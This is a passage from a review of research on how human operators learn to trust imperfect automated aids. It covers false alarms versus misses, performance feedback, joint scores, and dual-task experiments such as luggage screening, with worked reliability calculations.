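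Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, had people search for targets with an aid that missed some of them on either easy or difficult trials. People who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones. A person who misses an obvious target will probably miss a faint one too, but a machine that misses an obvious target may still detect a faint one.

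### False alarms and misses

Two aids can be equally reliable and call for opposite behaviour. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on mine detection, shows how to build such a pair. Each block with the aid had 100 trials, half of them with a mine. In one block the aid made 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and in another it made 12 false alarms and 5 misses. It was right on 83% of trials in both blocks. In the block with fewer false alarms, 87% of its "mine" calls and 80% of its "no mine" calls were correct. In the other block, the figures were 79% and 88%.

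Sanchez used a sharper contrast, giving half his participants an aid that made 10 false alarms and 1 miss, and the other half an aid that made 10 misses and 1 false alarm.

| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Alarms that were true | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 51 (98%) |
| Silences that were right | 179 of 180 (99%) | 179 of 189 (95%) |

With the false-alarm aid, it makes sense to check the alarms and ignore the silences, and with the aid that mostly missed deer, to do the reverse. Participants learned to do this. Among younger adults who saw errors throughout the session, nearly everyone with the false-alarm aid looked outside during silences at first, but only about one in five did by the half-hour mark. Around two-thirds of those with the other aid were still looking during silences at that point.

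Participants took longer to learn about alarms than about silences. In the first half hour, both groups of younger adults checked alarms about equally often. In the second, the trend line for those with the miss-prone aid fell from 58% checking to 12%, while about three-quarters of those with the false-alarm aid went on checking. Each group had only 10 people, so these figures are rough. Sanchez attributes the delay to alarms being harder to ignore than silences. Another possible reason is that silences outnumbered alarms by at least three to one, so participants had more chances to learn about silences.

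The type of error did not affect how reliable participants thought their aid was overall, even though they had learned enough about it to change how they used it. An operator can therefore understand an aid better than a single percentage suggests, and a trainer who wants to know what operators have learned should ask about alarms and silences separately.

But trust was higher with the false-alarm aid, which Sanchez had not expected. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results, possibly because the two errors had different consequences. In Johnson's flight simulation, for example, participants had to take an extra step to check false alarms, and older adults gave lower reliability estimates when false alarms predominated. Sanchez made the penalties equal, so participants lost one acre whether they hit a deer the aid had missed or swerved at a false alarm. But checking still took time away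 from the other task, and an operator who doesn't trust the aid when it is silent has far more checking to do than one who doesn't trust its alarms.

There is also some evidence that false alarms have a wider effect than misses. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, summarise an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which more misses reduced reliance but not compliance, while more false alarms reduced both. Sanchez's results don't contradict this, because he compared the two kinds of aid with each other. People with the false-alarm aid could have checked less than the other group when the aid was silent, but still more than they would have with a perfect aid.

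### What operators expect before the first trial

Instructions can change how people use an aid before they have seen it work. In three studies, Mayer and colleagues varied how they described an automated system. Even subtle differences in the description changed people's expectations, which in turn affected how much they depended on the system. In the last study, younger and older adults received packages and dispatched trucks in a simulated warehouse over four blocks. The effect of the description lasted through some successes and failures but apparently disappeared with more experience. By then, participants were responding to the errors the system made when it gave an alarm.

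The more a trainer overstates an aid's reliability, the faster practice should correct the operator's belief. Suppose a trainer says that an aid is 95% reliable when it is really 75% reliable. An error is five times as likely with a 75% aid as with a 95% aid (0.25/0.05), and a success is 0.79 times as likely (0.75/0.95). If the operator sees 5 errors and 15 successes, the evidence favours the true figure by 5⁵ × 0.79¹⁵, or about 90 to 1. If the aid is really 90% reliable and makes 2 errors in 20 trials, the evidence favours the true figure by only 1.5 to 1. A short practice block can therefore reveal a large exaggeration, but the operator will still believe a small one afterwards.

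If practice makes an aid look less reliable than it is, that belief may last longer than the same calculation implies. When operators can learn about an aid only by using it, those who expect it to perform poorly may ignore it and never see the evidence that would change their minds.

Promising high reliability could also make the first error more damaging. Sanchez cites Wickens and Xu's argument that the first failure lowers trust more than later ones do, and that this depends largely on what people were told beforehand. He found the evidence limited and mixed. His own instructions were deliberately vague. Participants were told that the aid was "very reliable, but not perfect", and if they asked how often it would be wrong, the experimenter claimed not to know. Most participants still underestimated the aid's reliability, which was 95.4%, so a general assurance of high reliability was not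 enough to make their estimates accurate.

Experience of the job also affects how people use an aid. Sanchez tested, in the condition with errors throughout, 20 young men who had operated farm vehicles. They checked alarms more than the students did, but their trust and estimates of reliability were no different.

### Declines that come without a signal

An estimate of reliability learned in practice can go out of date if the aid deteriorates later. Tan and colleagues studied such unannounced declines with aids whose errors were either false alarms or misses. They point out that operators have to infer a decline from errors that are few and partly random.

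Chance makes a decline in reliability hard to detect, even for an operator who sees every error. Suppose an operator has learned that an aid is 90% reliable and so expects 2 errors in 20 trials. They report a decline if they see 4 or more. If the aid's reliability has fallen to 80%, they will report it 59% of the time, but they will also report a decline 13% of the time when nothing has changed. Waiting for 5 errors would reduce the false reports, but the operator would then miss most declines of this size.

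When operators see no outcomes, they have even less evidence of the aid's reliability. Rittenberg and colleagues' participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary from one block to the next, but not when or in which direction. In the group whose aid got steadily worse, trust fell only after a delay.

Practice with a steady aid teaches operators what normal performance looks like, which they need to know to recognise a decline, but it doesn't let them experience a decline. A trainer can include a period in which the aid deteriorates, but operators will then estimate its normal reliability from experience that includes those extra errors.

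### Representative practice or extra errors

The same conflict arises for any aid that is usually right. A representative practice block, which samples errors at their true rate, may show none. Sanchez's miss-prone aid missed a deer on 10 of 240 events. If misses came at random at that rate, an operator would need 71 events, or about 18 minutes, for a 95% chance of seeing one. The aid gave only one false alarm in the 240 events, so an operator would need 718 events, or three hours, for the same chance of seeing a false alarm.

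An operator who has never seen an error may not know what one looks like, and may conclude that checking is pointless. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* that reliability promotes trust but may also impair people's monitoring.

Error-enriched practice solves that problem by including more errors than the job will. Sanchez's training did this in five minutes of practice on the aided task alone, during which the aid detected eight deer, missed one and gave one false alarm. Everyone therefore saw both kinds of error, but at 24 errors an hour, compared with 11 in the main session. Both groups had the same training, in which eight of nine alarms were true. This understated how often alarms would be true for people who then worked with the miss-prone aid (98%) and slightly overstated it for those with the false-alarm aid (83%).

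This may help explain why participants checked so much at first. Almost all the younger adults in the groups whose aid made errors throughout began by checking both alarms and silences, and those with the miss-prone aid took half an hour or more to stop checking alarms that were nearly always true. Novelty and caution could have had the same effect, and Sanchez had no group that trained without errors to compare.

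A trainer could put the extra errors first and follow them with a longer stretch at the true rate. Sanchez's results support this order, because people's final estimates were no lower after early errors than after errors spread over the hour. Holland and Neyedli's results suggest that the early stretch should not be so bad that the aid looks useless. By the usual break-even figure, the aid should stay above about 70% reliable during that stretch.

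The mix of errors matters as well as the number. If a trainer doubles both false alarms and misses, operators may misjudge the overall error rate but still learn which error is more common. If the trainer shows one of each, as Sanchez did, operators learn to recognise both but don't learn whether to check the aid when it sounds an alarm or when it stays silent.

Trainers can also tell operators that the block contains extra errors, but operators then have to correct for them when estimating the aid's reliability. An operator who sees 4 errors in 20 trials, and knows that this is four times the usual number, should estimate the aid's reliability at 95%, although it was right in only 80% of those trials.

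## Telling operators how the aid, or they themselves, performed

Trainers can point out errors that operators would otherwise miss. They can show the right answer after every trial, report a score for the aid or the operator, or warn operators that they trust the aid too much or too little. But an operator who learns that an aid is better than they thought doesn't always use it more.

### Two hundred slides and a hidden soldier

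Dzindolet, Pierce and their colleagues tested the effect of a final score in experiments with photographs of military terrain. Students looked at 200 slides for about three-quarters of a second each, and about half showed a camouflaged soldier. They said whether they had seen a soldier and how sure they were before seeing the aid's answer. For some students, the aid was a computer program that searched for contrasts suggesting a person. Others received what the researchers described as an earlier participant's answers.

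At the start, the students expected, on average, that the machine would make 14 errors in 200 slides, a reliability of 93%, and that the human aid would make 46.

After the last slide, the researchers told half the participants how many errors the aid had made. According to Du and colleagues' summary of the version published in 2002, these participants rated the aid more favourably than the others did, whether it was automated or human.

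One possible reason is that participants who heard no score counted disagreements as the aid's mistakes. If a participant is right on 80% of 200 slides, the aid is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated, the participant will count 52 errors by the aid when it made only 20. Telling participants the aid's true number of errors corrects this overcount.

The participants then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. The researchers would draw 10 of the 200 slides at random and pay 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Of the participants who had learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. When the researchers asked for reasons in one of the experiments, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

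The stakes were low. A participant who was right on 80% of slides and had a 90% reliable aid would, on average, get one fewer answer in ten right by choosing their own answers, and so lose 50 cents. Some people may be happy to pay that to back their own judgement. The experiment shows that people can know an aid is better and still not choose it, but the 81% figure may not apply to jobs with higher stakes.

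In a follow-up from 2000, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce told participants about the aid's superior performance after each slide (continuous feedback), at the end of the 200 slides (cumulative feedback), or both. Disuse of the aid fell, so scores can change some people's choices, although most participants in the earlier experiment kept to their own answers.

Knowing why an aid errs affects operators differently from knowing how often it errs. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that people who had seen an aid make errors distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and use even when the aid did not warrant them, so it did not consistently improve calibration.

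The order of events in a trial may matter too. In another of the group's experiments, participants saw the aid's answer before giving their own. They were wrong on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. The researchers concluded that people who see the advice first are more prone to misuse than to disuse. This does not follow from the figures, because anyone who gives weight to a useful aid will be wrong more often when the aid is wrong. Someone who always follows a 90% reliable aid will be wrong on every slide where the aid is wrong and on none where it is right, and that may still be the best they can do.

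### What operators learn without feedback

A participant who answers first and then sees the aid disagree knows that one of them is wrong. An operator who follows the aid without checking gets no such evidence of error. If the drone observer reports a threat at every "danger" call and keeps steering at every "safe" call, a 70% reliable aid looks just like a perfect one, apart from how often it makes each call, and more trials of the same sort will not reveal its errors.

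Checking only some calls gives a distorted picture of the aid's reliability. The next table shows the effect for the drone aid from the first example, which makes 20 false alarms and 10 misses in 100 trials, if the observer counts every unchecked call as correct.

| Calls the observer checks | Errors found | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Only "safe" calls | 10 | 90% |
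| Only "danger" calls | 20 | 80% |
| All | 30 | 70% |

An observer who treats unchecked calls as missing evidence avoids this mistake but still does not learn whether those calls were correct. Complacency can then persist, because an operator who does not check finds no errors and so sees no reason to check.

A trainer without time for full feedback could have operators check a random sample of the aid's calls. If they checked 10 of the drone aid's 40 "safe" calls, operators would find two or three misses on average. An operator who instead checked only the calls that looked doubtful would probably find a higher share of errors than the aid makes overall.

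In some jobs, operators learn of certain errors from what happens next. A driver may hit a deer that the aid missed, but a driver who swerves at a false alarm without looking may never learn that the road was clear. Drivers would then know far more about the aid's misses than about its false alarms.

### Why a joint score hides who was wrong

The easiest score to keep is often the joint score, the share of final decisions that were right. Suppose the operator follows the aid on a share f of trials and decides alone on the rest. If the aid is right with probability r on the trials where the operator follows it, and the operator is right with probability h on the others, the joint score is

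J = f × r + (1 − f) × h.

If f is one half, a joint score of 80% could come from a 90% reliable aid and a 70% accurate operator, or from a 70% reliable aid and a 90% accurate operator. Despite their identical scores, the first operator should probably use the aid more and the second should probably use it less.

An operator who knew their own accuracy could work out the aid's:

r = (J − (1 − f) × h) / f.

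Operators can estimate the aid's reliability accurately only if they judge their own accuracy correctly. In the first case above, an operator who believes they are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, will estimate that the 90% reliable aid is 80% reliable. The less they follow the aid, the more such errors matter. If they follow it on a quarter of trials, each point of overconfidence lowers their estimate of the aid by three points.

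In the mine-detection experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, the aid was right on 83% of trials. Participants were right on 84% in their second block without it, and on 81% and 82% in the two blocks with it. A trainer who saw only those last two joint scores could not tell what either the aid or the person had contributed.

The joint score would also hide how much better the person and the aid could have done together. By a standard calculation from signal detection theory, a mathematical model of such tasks, a person and an aid who are each right about 84% of the time and err independently could together be right about 90% of the time. To do so, the person would have to require less evidence of a mine when the aid reported one and more when it did not. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley compared people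 who had 93% reliable aids with seven statistical models of joint decisions, and they note that people with aids often do worse than an ideal combination would.

Operators also improve during practice, which makes it harder to separate their own performance from the aid's. The mine-detection participants got 70% right in their first unaided block and 84% in their second. If a trainer reports a rising joint score while operators are still learning the task, the operators may credit the aid with their own progress.

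Even when feedback identifies who was right, people may judge an aid by more than its own accuracy. Yang and colleagues discuss outcome bias, in which the final result affects how people judge the aid, and the contrast effect, in which a correct aid gains more trust when the person was wrong. In their example of the contrast effect, a computer system diagnoses skin cancer in two patients, Amy and Marina, and expert reviewers confirm that it is right. A doctor diagnoses the cancer only in Amy. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but it corrects a mistake only in Marina's. In the picture-memory experiment, trust rose more after advice that saved people from an error, which fits this effect. An operator who sees only the joint result cannot separate the aid's accuracy from its effect on the outcome.

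### The right answer after every trial

Operators who see the right answer after every trial can score both the aid and themselves. The students in the ship experiments saw these answers, and their estimates of the aid's reliability followed its actual reliability, but late and incompletely.

Trust ratings seem to respond less to feedback. In the colour-judging task, Holland and Neyedli showed people the correct answer every time, but participants' trust did not follow changes in the aid's reliability. Rittenberg and colleagues' participants did the same task without feedback, and those whose aid became less reliable eventually lost trust in it. These were separate experiments, so comparing them can't show that feedback made trust less responsive, but it gives no sign that feedback made trust more responsive.

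Feedback may also do little to help operators recognise when to overrule an aid. In two experiments with 518 adults, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* compared people who got feedback after every trial of a perceptual task with people who got none. Feedback reduced bias, but it did not improve people's perceptual sensitivity or make their confidence a better guide to which of their answers were right. The participants had no aid, but if the result carries over to operators who do, feedback may correct a tendency to say "threat" too often without helping them spot the trials on which they should trust their own judgement over the aid's.

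### A score for the aid or a score for the operator

An operator deciding whether to use an aid estimates both the aid's accuracy and their own. If either estimate is wrong, giving the operator a score for that one can correct the decision.

Suppose the operator is right 75% of the time and the aid 80%. An operator who knows the aid's accuracy but believes their own is 85% will reject the aid, even though it is better. Telling them their own score should change their mind, whereas they already know the aid's. If they instead know their own accuracy but put the aid's at 65%, they need to be told the aid's score. Dzindolet and her colleagues expected most people to overestimate themselves, which would make it valuable to tell operators their own scores.

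In *Feedback on system or operator performance*, Sarter and Lu (2019) had two groups of ten people identify targets with an automated aid. One group received feedback on the aid's performance and the other on their own performance. Both groups worked through four scenarios in which the aid's reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time.

Feedback on the aid's performance was better than feedback on the operator's own performance at helping people promptly adjust their estimates of the aid's reliability, especially when the change in reliability was large and long-lasting. This is unsurprising, because operators can learn little about the aid from their own score unless they also know when they followed it. Trust ratings and performance did not differ between the groups. Sarter and Lu suggest that trust and performance are closely linked, and that both matter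 more than perceived reliability for whether people rely on automation.

Two groups of ten are weak support for that interpretation. With groups this small, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect on trust or performance. It also had no group without feedback, so equal performance does not mean that neither kind helped. The finding on perceived reliability is more informative, because the difference was clear even in a small experiment.

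### A warning that trust is off

Some systems monitor how people use advice and warn them when their trust seems inappropriate. A warning is quicker to read than a table of scores, but it can contain much less information.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a study from the University of Western Australia, tested such warnings in simulated missions with uninhabited vehicles, where participants agreed or disagreed with automated advice. If someone's trust was inappropriate, the system showed them a message to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. People who received these messages were no more accurate at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice than a group who received none.

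Every participant also used both a less and a more transparent version of the automation. The more transparent version, which showed more of the basis for its advice, improved the accuracy and speed of their decisions, as well as their ratings of workload, trust and usability. The warnings did not increase these benefits.

The likely difference between transparency and an instruction to check carefully is the information each gives the operator. The instruction gives no information about how often the aid is right or what is wrong with its present advice. Transparency can help with the present advice, even when the operator's estimate of overall reliability is poor. Participants may also have already been checking as carefully as they could. The result is evidence against general reminders to be careful, but not against more specific messages, such as telling an operator that they rejected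 12 of the aid's last 40 recommendations and that 10 of those 12 were correct.

### Feedback that users give to a system

In some machine-learning systems, users give feedback to the system rather than receive feedback about it, correcting its outputs so that it can improve. Users must judge each output in order to correct it, so these systems also show what people conclude about reliability from errors they have noticed themselves.

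Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, ran three experiments with simulated systems that were always 80% accurate. In the first, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which the system was meant to mark every human face with a box. Some participants only reported whether the system was right. Others also corrected its errors by deleting or adding boxes. Half the conditions included a claim that the system was learning from the feedback, with a 45-second pause between rounds to support this claim, but the system never changed. After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy without having counted its errors.

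Accuracy estimates fell between the first round and the third. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected the boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than people who did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their accuracy estimates or their trust.

The paper's abstract goes further, stating that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. The group's earlier study had found this, but the expanded experiment supports it only weakly. Two of the expanded experiment's four conditions reused data from the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication.

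The other two experiments used extracts from history and computer science textbooks. The system classified each extract by subject and listed the five words that contributed most to the classification. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 extracts. This time, estimates rose between the first and third rounds, both among 144 online workers and among 94 students. Neither whether people gave feedback nor the type they gave made a significant difference.

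Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the text task being more subjective. People can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, but not about whether a face is in a given place, and participants may have come to accept the system's reasoning about the texts. This is possible, but the tasks differed in other ways. A missed face is an obvious mistake, and Madhavan and colleagues found that people lose trust in an aid when it fails at something easy. Participants who gave no feedback on the texts also raised their estimates, so the chance to shape the system cannot explain the rise.

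For a trainer, the most useful result is the drift in participants' estimates. The share of errors was the same in every round, but estimates fell in one task and rose in the other. These participants could recognise the system's errors, because the researchers excluded anyone who accurately judged fewer than 75% of its errors or fewer than 75% of its correct outputs. Seeing the errors was not enough to keep their beliefs steady, whereas a tally after each round would have shown 80% every time.

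### From a corrected belief to a different decision

Feedback on performance can change an operator's belief without giving them a reason to act differently. Suppose an operator is right 75% of the time and thinks the aid is right 60% of the time. If they learn that the aid is right 70% of the time, their estimate improves, but they should still prefer their own judgement when they have to choose one or the other. If they learn that it is right 85% of the time, they should switch to the aid. So when researchers find that feedback improved operators' estimates but didn't change their behaviour, the operators may not have ignored it. The researchers need to check whether the correction was large enough to change which choice was better.

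People sometimes keep choosing the worse option even after seeing scores for themselves and the aid. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) lists three causes of misuse and disuse. Operators may not realise that they can choose between the aid and doing the task themselves, they may misjudge how well either would do, or they may knowingly choose the worse option. Scores can correct a misjudgement, but they add nothing new for someone who knowingly prefers the worse option. Many of the students who staked money on their own inferior answers may have done so knowingly, although some may not have believed the scores.

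One proposed reason that operators avoid using an aid is that they feel they are competing with it. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, named this motive after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. They hypothesised that the more people have invested in performing well without automation, the less willing they are to use it. If so, long unaided practice could give operators a better idea of their own accuracy but also make them reluctant to use an aid.

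These experiments support reporting the aid's performance separately from the operator's. They give less support to expecting that this will immediately change trust or behaviour. A trainer who wants to change behaviour should check first whether operators know both scores, and then whether they have a reason to care about the difference.

The report could also give separate results for alarms and silences, since an operator cannot tell from one overall score which calls to check. Predictive values are the best figures for this. Du and colleagues found that people given those values or the overall reliability used a drone aid more appropriately than people given hit and correct rejection rates.

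A score from a short block is based on few trials, so a trainer who announces "88%" after 8 trials can make a lucky run look like the aid's usual reliability. If the aid has a longer record under similar conditions, the score from that record is better to report.

The timing of feedback also matters when operators practise with two tasks. A tally at the end of the block, unlike a message after every trial, takes no attention from either task, and it includes errors that operators were too busy to notice. It does not show which situations produced those errors unless the trainer breaks the results down or goes back over the trials with the operators.

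## Judging the same aid with and without a second task

If operators get no tally at the end of a block, their belief about an aid depends on what they notice while they work. The main argument for single-task practice is that people notice more when they have only one thing to do, so they should estimate the aid's reliability more accurately.

There seems to be no published experiment in which some people practise with the aid alone, others practise with it alongside a second task, and both groups then judge how reliable it is. Researchers generally give everyone the same practice and vary something else. In the drone experiment behind *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), all participants practised steering for 30 trials and then did 8 trials of steering and threat detection together, so nobody practised with the aid alone. In *Understanding the Effect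 of Workload on Automation Use*, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) studied how workload affects younger and older adults while they use an imperfect system, which concerns working conditions rather than practice.

The claim for single-task practice is therefore a hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which people judged an aid both with and without a second task.

### From a second task to a worse belief

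The argument has four steps:

1. To notice an error, an operator has to attend to both the aid's advice and the truth.
2. A second task takes some of that attention.
3. The operator therefore registers fewer outcomes.
4. With fewer outcomes, the operator's belief stays nearer to where it started.

If a message after each trial shows whether the aid was right, operators can notice its errors at a glance. Without feedback, they can judge the aid only against their own answers, and a second task can make those answers worse. By the earlier formula for how often operator and aid agree, an operator who is 90% accurate and blames the aid for every disagreement will estimate the reliability of a 90% reliable aid at 82%. If a second task lowers the operator's accuracy to 75%, that estimate falls to 70%.

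Some second tasks take more attention than others. Phillips and Madhavan, in *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, started from multiple resource theory, which predicts that tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources. Two visual tasks should interfere more than a visual task and a listening task, and two tasks involving words should interfere more than one involving words and one involving shapes or positions. An operator might therefore search a picture almost as well while listening to a radio, but struggle to do so while reading.

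Strickland and colleagues note that, besides pausing their learning about the aid, busy operators might learn less from each outcome. They also cite a model by Farrell and Lewandowsky in which operators learn not to respond when automation is doing a task, and have to divide their learning among several tasks.

The delta rule, by which people correct a fixed share of their prediction error after each outcome, gives a way to calculate the effect on belief. After n registered outcomes, the expected belief is

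reliability + (starting belief − reliability) × (1 − learning rate)^n.

Suppose that an aid is 90% reliable and an operator starts at 50% with a learning rate of 0.1. After 20 registered outcomes, the expected belief is 0.90 − 0.40 × 0.9^20, or about 85%. If a second task makes the operator miss half of those outcomes, the expected belief is 0.90 − 0.40 × 0.9^10, or about 76%. (Taking in all 20 outcomes at half the learning rate would also give about 76%.)

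These figures are hypothetical, and the 9-point difference depends heavily on the assumed values. In the next table, the aid is still 90% reliable but the other assumptions change.

| Learning rate | Starting belief | Belief after 20 registered outcomes | Belief after 10 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 85% | 76% | 9 |
| 0.35 | 50% | 90% | 89% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 88% | 84% | 4 |
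| 0.03 | 74% | 81% | 78% | 3 |

The last row uses the average starting belief and average slow learning rate from one of the ship-classification conditions, so it is probably more realistic than the first row. A fast learner loses little because 10 outcomes are enough, and someone whose starting belief is nearly correct has little to learn.

The advantage would also fade once the real work began. Suppose one operator finishes practice believing the aid is 85% reliable and another believing it is 76% reliable. If both then do 40 trials with a second task and notice half the outcomes, the gap between their estimates shrinks to about 1 percentage point. The gap would last longer if busy operators stopped tracking the aid altogether, because practice would then be their main chance to learn how reliable it is.

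All of this assumes that busy operators miss successes and errors equally often. If they register every success but only half the errors, their belief about a 90% reliable aid will approach 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or 95%, and more practice won't correct it. Their belief about a 55% reliable aid will approach 71%. If they instead register every error but only half the successes, their beliefs will approach 82% and 38%.

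A second task could make a good aid look worse than it is, because the operator's belief in its reliability has not yet risen far enough, or better than it is, because the operator has overlooked its errors. Single-task practice should help in both cases. If the operator is only learning slowly, a longer block of two-task practice would also help, but an operator who systematically overlooks errors will go on overestimating the aid.

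### Searching for insurgents while answering a radio

In one experiment, 48 people aged 18 to 59 searched for insurgents in video from a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. An aid showed people's locations on a map and classified each person as an insurgent or not. Participants accepted or rejected its classifications. The aid was 93% reliable for one group, 75% reliable for another, and 55% reliable for a third group.

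Every participant did the search both on its own and with a radio task, in which they listened for messages to the call sign "Arrow" and pressed the coloured, numbered button each message specified. The researchers varied which condition came first. They also paused the task three times to ask participants about the aid's reliability, their trust in it and their workload.

The estimates and trust ratings did not support the researchers' prediction that people would judge the aid appropriately when searching was their only task but trust the worst aid too much when they also had the radio task.

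| Aid's reliability | Mean estimate | Mean trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 84% | 3.7 |
| 75% | 64% | 2.5 |
| 55% | 60% | 2.0 |

The radio task had no significant effect on either measure, and people estimated reliability poorly with or without it. They underestimated the two better aids and slightly overestimated the worst. Their estimates for the 75% and 55% aids differed by less than 5 points, although the true difference was 20. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in estimates runs from −3 to 12 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

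Slow learning could explain some of this pattern. If all participants had started out believing the aid was about 69% reliable, and that belief still had 35% of its original weight, their average estimates for the best and worst aids would be close to those the researchers found. But the same calculation gives 73% for the middle aid, which is 9 points higher than the average estimate they found. Participants may also have scored the aid against their own imperfect judgement.

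The experiment is a weak test of the argument for single-task practice. The three aids made one, four and seven errors, which implies only 15 or 16 classifications in each condition. The radio task also seems to have been easy. It raised average workload ratings from 26 to 29, on a questionnaire that usually runs to 100, and did not significantly affect how well people searched. Participants may therefore have had enough attention left to judge the aid, in which case the radio task would not be expected to change their estimates. The researchers suggest that harder or longer tasks might have produced clearer results.

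The search may have been easy too. The aid's reliability had no significant effect on search performance, even though some people had a 55% reliable aid and others a 93% reliable one. People could apparently identify insurgents without the aid. That would make its errors easy to spot even with a radio to answer, but it makes the poor estimates of its reliability harder to explain.

The design would also hide part of any real effect. Each person used the same aid in both conditions, so whether they began with the search alone or with the radio, they carried what they had learned about the aid into the second condition. Under the delta rule, everyone would have registered the same number of outcomes by the end of the second condition, in either order. Only the first condition would differ, so averaging the two orders would halve the gap. Comparing only people's first conditions would be fairer,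 but would leave few participants. Judging from the reported statistics, the analyses of estimates and trust included only 36 of the 48 people, or about 12 per aid.

Asking participants about reliability during the task may have reduced the effect further. After the first pause, they knew they would probably be asked again, so they had one more reason than an ordinary operator to keep track of how reliable the aid was.

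The radio task did make participants agree with the worst aid more often. On average, they agreed with 7.41 of its classifications when searching was their only task and 8.45 when they also had the radio task. The researchers think participants had too little attention left to deal with the aid properly, and they call such errors overreliance.

That may be right, but the number of agreements does not establish it. The aid made seven errors in 15 or 16 classifications, so a participant who judged every classification correctly would have agreed with it eight or nine times, and an average of 8.45 is not excessive in itself. To demonstrate overreliance, the researchers would have to show that the extra agreements were with incorrect advice. Search performance did not change significantly, so it gives no sign of that. The evidence that the radio affected agreement differently across the three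 aids is also weak, with a p-value of about 0.04.

### Screening luggage with songs or text

Phillips and Madhavan used a longer task and varied the kind of distraction. On the first day, 81 students looked for knives in 100 X-ray images of luggage, without an aid or a second task. On the second day, they screened two blocks of 200 images with an aid that was 70% accurate. After each image, a text message gave the aid's verdict, the student decided whether to stop the bag, and the program gave feedback. One bag in five contained a knife.

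In one of the two blocks, each student also had a counting task. Some listened to songs and counted either the word "me" or a particular sound. Others read text beside the X-ray image and counted either "me" or a particular symbol. Half the students counted in the first block and half in the second. After each block, the students rated their trust in the aid on 12 statements and estimated its reliability separately for bags with and without a knife.

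Estimates for bags without a knife showed no significant effects. For bags with a knife, the effect of distraction depended on whether it was visual or auditory. Students with a visual task estimated the aid's reliability at 55% without distraction and 57% with it. Students with an auditory task estimated it at 57% without distraction and 50% with it.

This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the argument. Reading interferes with looking at X-ray images more than listening does, so students given the visual task should have missed more information about the aid. Yet their estimates hardly changed, while the estimates of students who listened to songs fell by 7 points.

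Phillips and Madhavan instead argue that visual distraction did more harm, citing the higher estimate and the lower confidence in disagreeing with the aid. This would fit the possibility that busy people may overlook an aid's errors and so overestimate it. But the estimate rose by less than 2 points, and each average had a standard error of nearly 4. Their interpretation also doesn't explain the larger fall in the auditory groups.

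The effects on trust differed even among tasks that used the same sense. The next table shows trust scores and how often students agreed with the aid when it reported a knife.

| Second task | Trust without it | Trust with it | Agreement with "knife" calls without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a word in songs | 63.5 | 59.8 | 74% | 70% |
| Count a sound in songs | 46.2 | 50.6 | 65% | 72% |
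| Count a word in text | 47.0 | 49.9 | 58% | 65% |
| Count a symbol in text | 54.0 | 49.3 | 66% | 68% |

Trust rose in two groups and fell in two, by 3 to 5 points in each. The average of the four groups was 52.7 without a second task and 52.4 with one, so the second task did not make people more or less trusting overall.

Phillips and Madhavan suggest that counting symbols was demanding enough to prevent complacency, so students noticed more of the aid's errors and trusted it less. They think counting sounds interfered with the screening but did not prevent complacency, so trust rose. If a demanding second task can make people notice more errors, the second step of the argument for single-task practice is doubtful. However, Phillips and Madhavan offered these explanations after seeing the results, and similar reasoning could explain almost any combination of rises and falls in trust.

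Some of the results could also be due to chance. Phillips and Madhavan analysed seven measures, and their design allows seven effects to be tested for each, or 49 in all. At the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three of those would be significant even if distraction and its type made no difference. They report four significant effects, including the one for estimated reliability (p = 0.043). Another group of students might well show a different pattern.

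It is also hard to tell whether distraction made the estimates less accurate, because the right answer depends on how students understood the question. If the aid was 70% accurate both on bags with knives and on bags without, it would have caught 28 of the 40 knives in a block and given 48 false alarms. The right answer for bags that contained a knife would then be 70%. But a student could easily have estimated how often the aid was right when it reported a knife, which would be 28 times out of 76, or 37%. The auditory groups' fall from 57% to 50% took them further from 70% but closer to 37%.

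The length of the blocks also limits the experiment. With a learning rate of 0.03, a student who registered only 100 of the 200 outcomes in a block would have 5% of their starting belief left. A starting belief 20 points too low would leave the final estimate only 1 point too low. Even if distraction slows learning, it should therefore have almost no effect here, so finding no effect would not count against slower learning. Insurgent searchers had few enough trials for missed outcomes to matter, but their second task was easy. Luggage screeners had so many trials that they could miss half the outcomes and still learn the aid's reliability.

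Neither experiment compared types of practice. Phillips and Madhavan gave all the luggage screeners the same first day to bring them to a similar level, and did not examine the effects of training.

### Agreeing more without believing more

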